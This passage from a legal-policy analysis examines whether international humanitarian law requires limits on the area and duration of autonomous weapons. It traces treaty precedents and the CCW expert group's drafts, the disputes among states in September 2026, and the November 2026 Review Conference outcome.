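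Finally, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (Schmitt, 2013) distinguishes the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of its use. A rifle is lawful although someone can shoot a civilian with it, whereas biological weapons are unlawful even against soldiers. By the same reasoning, a drone that can search for hours may be a lawful weapon, but its commander is responsible for where and how long it searches.

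Moyes's 2016 reply on weapon reviews was that a review cannot protect the concept of an attack if the weapon under review is what causes lawyers to stretch that concept. This is a fair warning about a risk, but he gives no example of a military that has stretched the concept. His replies in Article 36's 2019 paper are stronger. Each state conducts its own reviews, so they cannot create a shared standard. Reviewers also test a weapon against established obligations, and no explicit obligations cover some of the central questions. For example, a state might approve a weapon that rewrites its own target profile, then argue that later changes to the profile need no new review because the weapon itself has not changed. Schmitt's distinction points to a further gap, because if area and duration belong to the use of a weapon, a reviewer can approve the weapon without settling how widely or for how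 long anyone may use it.

The two sides agree more about area and duration than their conclusions suggest. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, oppose a ban on autonomous weapons and see no problem in principle with using them against tanks in remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. Yet they accept, as Brehm notes, that the weapon would need to be "capable of geographic restriction", and that it would need a time limit because few areas are always free of civilians. They therefore agree with Moyes that both area and duration can determine whether an attack is lawful. The two sides still disagree about whether commanders should set the limits case by case or states should set them in advance.

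McFarland and Jensen seem to be right that IHL has no separate rule of human control, but it is harder to show that existing law is sufficient. A reasonable commander has to compare the harm and advantage expected from "the attack", and so must first know which strikes belong to it. The reasonableness test does not specify which strikes those are. The ICRC's approach does, but it is one view among several.

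### Limits that treaties already contain

States have sometimes avoided the question by writing limits for a particular weapon into a treaty. Three treaties do this for weapons triggered by sensors or contact.

| Treaty | Time | Place | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII (1907), on naval contact mines | Drifting mines must become harmless within an hour of their layer losing control, and moored mines as soon as they break loose | No laying off enemy coasts and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping | No limit |
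| CCW Amended Protocol II (1996), on landmines and booby-traps | At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days | Anti-personnel mines without these features only in marked, fenced and monitored areas | No limit |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), on sensor-fuzed submunitions exempt from its ban | Electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation | No limit | Fewer than ten submunitions in each munition, each designed to engage a single target object |

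These treaties show that states can agree on firm limits, some of them numerical, without first agreeing on what an attack is or how much control is meaningful. In 2019, however, Moyes called limits on the number and scale of strikes "perhaps inevitably arbitrary" and preferred general principles for the time being. The landmine protocol's 30-day limit is also arbitrary, since 29 or 31 days would have worked about as well, but it gives soldiers and manufacturers a clear standard.

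The cluster munitions rule is a weaker precedent than it first appears. The ICRC describes it as limiting the scope of an attack, but its numerical limit applies to each munition, and a commander may fire many at once. The exemption also does not make every use lawful. According to a legal commentary quoted in Article 36's 2019 paper, an attack with these submunitions is more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a town where military and civilian vehicles are mixed.

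The treaty limits also do not show that general IHL already contained the same limits. The negotiators may have been spelling out what they thought the law required, or adding rules because it required too little. The treaties bind only the states that join them, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The history of landmines also gives some support to people who doubt that limits on time and place are enough. A year after states adopted the 1996 protocol, a large majority of them decided that its restrictions did not protect civilians enough and banned anti-personnel mines. They did not ban anti-vehicle mines, and in 2006 a group of 25 states reaffirmed fencing and monitoring for those. So a limit on time or place may be acceptable for one target profile and inadequate for another. A suitable limit also depends on the kind of weapon,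 which the negotiators in 1996 knew. A thirty-day limit would not restrict a drone that can fly for an hour, and a limit short enough to restrict drones over a town might be needlessly strict for a weapon that hunts warships in the open sea.

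## What have states in the CCW accepted about limits on area and duration?

The parties to the CCW have agreed that limiting where and how long an autonomous weapon operates is a way to comply with IHL. They have not agreed on a maximum area or time, and they still dispute whether a commander must set such limits in every attack. States accept the idea of these limits much more widely than when Moyes presented it to a CCW meeting in 2016, but mostly as guidance.

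### From "operational context" to explicit limits

In 2019 the GGE adopted 11 guiding principles. Under the one on interaction between people and machines, states should consider the "operational context" and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. This principle does not mention area or duration, though it fits Moyes's view that a weapon's predictability depends partly on its surroundings.

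The group was more specific in its 2023 report. It concluded that states should limit the types of targets these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Later that year, the CCW's parties asked the group to formulate elements of an "instrument", which could be a binding protocol or a political declaration. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined states' proposals into a rolling text in 2024 and kept revising it until September 2026.

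The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), goes into much more detail. Under paragraph 7 of its third section, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through several measures. Four of them affect area and duration:

- **7B:** The people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the scale of the operation. Scale includes target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously.
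- **7C:** The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- **7D:** Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- **7E:** The weapon operates only within a "defined perimeter" and only against military objects, to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians.

Paragraph 7B is close to Moyes's argument because it treats limits on area and duration as a way to keep a weapon's effects foreseeable. It gives no figures for either. It introduces the limits with "including by", so a state could argue that good surveillance or a reliable off switch would serve the same purpose.

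The perimeter requirement in 7E seems stricter, but a commander could meet it by drawing a line around 10,000 square kilometres. The clause would rule out a weapon that roams without any boundary, but it sets no time limit and would not ensure that the commander knows what is inside the boundary.

The verb "should" makes all of these measures recommendations. Paragraph 2 of the same section, however, prohibits the use of LAWS if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". A commander who sent a weapon over so wide an area that nobody could foresee its effects would therefore violate this prohibition, although the text only recommends the limits that might have prevented this. Paragraph 8 adds that states "must" take the measures into account when they design, develop and use LAWS, so an army would have to consider a limit on duration but could decide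 against it.

The December text falls well short of what Article 36 asked for. In 2020 Article 36 called for legal obligations to control the "time, duration and location of any use". It also wanted bans on weapons that target people, weapons whose triggering conditions nobody can effectively understand, and weapons that could change those conditions. Paragraphs 7B and 7C address some of these demands, but only as recommendations, and the text has no ban on targeting people. On timing, the text covers only how long a weapon operates. Article 36's "time" presumably also includes when it operates, which affects how old the commander's information is.

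### The July draft

In den Bosch circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July 2026, with the measures of control now in paragraph 36. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states to keep the measures at their current level of detail. But the draft had four measures, one fewer than the December text. It no longer included the restriction that the ICRC had understood 7E to impose, which limited LAWS to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It also seems to have dropped the defined perimeter.

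The ICRC wants the restriction back partly because an object's status can change while a weapon is searching. A civilian bus that carries soldiers can be a military objective because of its use, but it may return to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status. A long search is therefore riskier if the target profile includes objects that are only temporarily military. A limit on target types can reduce some of the same risk as a limit on duration, but it does not protect people who happen to be near a target.

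### The dispute of September 2026

The GGE met for the last time under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September. In den Bosch suggested new wording on control and human judgement (paragraph 36), context (paragraph 37) and the measures (paragraph 38). States disagreed about all three, according to an unofficial machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

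Israel regarded the measures as practical tools that a state may use where appropriate, and asked for a heading to that effect. It argued that the text should focus on the legal outcome that IHL requires and leave states to choose how to achieve it. Canada likewise said that the measures depend on context, that they are not existing obligations, and that states do not have to adopt all of them. Israel said that the United States and South Korea shared its understanding.

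According to Pakistan, the United States also wanted the text to recognise control through measures taken before anyone uses the weapon. Israel and others reported that the United States further suggested referring to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict, and judging the relevant factors in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time. The second suggestion would protect a commander who set a wide area after a careful assessment that turned out to be wrong.

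The ICRC replied that the measures are a minimum and that all of them are necessary, even if their details vary from case to case. It added that they set no precise limit on area or duration, and that armed forces already take such measures with existing weapons. Pakistan did not want states to pick and choose from the list. Bangladesh objected to phrases such as "can limit", which it feared would make the safeguards optional.

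The ICRC was not proposing one numerical limit for every weapon, which differences in context would be a good reason to reject. A rule could require commanders always to limit area and duration but let them choose limits that suit the circumstances. Israel's more fundamental objection to such a rule is that, if setting limits were a separate duty, a commander who neglected it could break the law in an attack that harmed no civilians and was otherwise lawful.

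Yet such limits are important in practice under Israel's own account of control. Israel said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. Area and duration are among the most obvious operational parameters, and an army that does not supervise a weapon during its mission has to rely more on what it decided beforehand.

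In den Bosch's new wording no longer included the number of engagements, on the argument that the "scale of the operation" already covered it. Norway accepted that argument but wanted the number restored, because a limit on how many times a weapon may strike before someone reauthorises it is a practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. Nigeria called the limit a concrete safeguard whose removal would unbalance the text. The ICRC also asked for its return and said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had done the same.

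States also disagreed about human control after activation. Ireland had proposed that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation of the weapon. Singapore considered this unworkable for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. It also thought the proposal implied constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy.

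Norway answered that the wording did not require constant control. If the law requires a person to make a judgement at a certain point, that person must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. Norway's version referred to cases where changing circumstances require a reassessment. Norway worried that In den Bosch's text would allow a single determination before activation to suffice in every case, despite the duty in Additional Protocol I to take constant care to spare civilians.

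This answers Singapore's general objection but does not fully answer its example. The crew could do nothing if a civilian aircraft entered the line of fire during the few seconds of an interception, so they would have to deal with that risk in advance, for instance by closing the airspace. However, fewer such changes can happen in those seconds than while a drone searches for hours, so Norway's requirement would affect long operations more than the air defences that concerned Singapore.

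Pakistan identified a related difference between its view and the American one, saying that care is a standard of conduct and capacity is an ability to act. If the law requires only care, a diligent commander complies even if nobody could have stopped the weapon. A requirement of capacity would bar the use of some weapons over long periods when communications are likely to fail.

### What the group adopted

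The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report's measures for complying with IHL include appropriate limits on the scale of operations, target types, duration and geographical scope, according to the Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The report also calls for states to operate LAWS under responsible human command and control, and to be able to stop or disable them where feasible. The article does not list the number of engagements among these limits, so Norway, Nigeria and the others seem to have failed to restore it.

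The report does not bind states. It presents elements of a possible instrument and leaves open whether that instrument should be a treaty. Some of the elements restate existing obligations, but the report does not create a new obligation to limit area and duration.

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said it could join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations and do not require constant direct human control, according to the UN transcript. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, also said that "must" in the text reflects only existing obligations that each state has accepted. It listed six paragraphs that use the word. Paragraph 36, on control, was not among them, but Türkiye said the list was incomplete.

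Other states had mixed reactions to the result a week later, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. The United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. Russia welcomed the report and accepted that human control is important, but it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control.

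The deletions may have affected the firmest rule in the December text, which prohibited using LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC, in a paper for the Review Conference, said a similar ban, on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, had wide support but did not reach the final document. The ICRC also concluded that the group had mostly confirmed general principles of IHL because it could not agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

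The report's definition of LAWS also determines which weapons the measures cover. It excludes cases where the people who plan or carry out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. Before the adoption, In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that these people have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects.

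This could matter for Moyes's example of a group of fighting vehicles that scatters over an increasingly wide area. If the commander has identified the group and fixed the time of the attack, the weapon might fall outside the definition. The recommended limits would then not apply to it, however far the vehicles scattered, although IHL still would.

Geographical limits are also difficult to define for networks of weapons and sensors. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, notes that the definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". One sensor may detect a target, software elsewhere may analyse the data, and a third component may fire. Because these roles can change during an operation, Sari argues that it may not be possible to determine in advance which components make up the weapon system.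 A limit on geographical scope would then have to specify whether it applies to where the network senses, where it strikes, or both.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

By early September, more than 70 states supported the group's elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

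The CCW's parties then met in Geneva from 16 November with several competing proposals for the GGE's next task, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the outcome:

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
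| Draft in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that states could apply a non-binding document at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also said that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is partly right for area and duration, because a limit that suits today's drones might not suit later ones, but a protocol could require commanders to set limits without fixing the figures. The point about speed is weaker because, on the American timetable, the first version of the document could come two years after the seven states' draft protocol.

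Those seven states wanted to settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations, without another round of discussions first. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

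The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent hours overnight on a few words. One diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

The conference endorsed the September elements and gave the GGE two more years to turn them into an instrument. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The group will examine how existing IHL applies to LAWS, which measures would help states implement it, and whether states need to codify or develop the law further. It will then recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which covered only the elements of an instrument,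 but states can still decide that limits on area and duration should remain voluntary.

The group will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. It must agree on its recommendation by consensus, so any state that opposed binding rules in November could prevent it from recommending a protocol in 2028.
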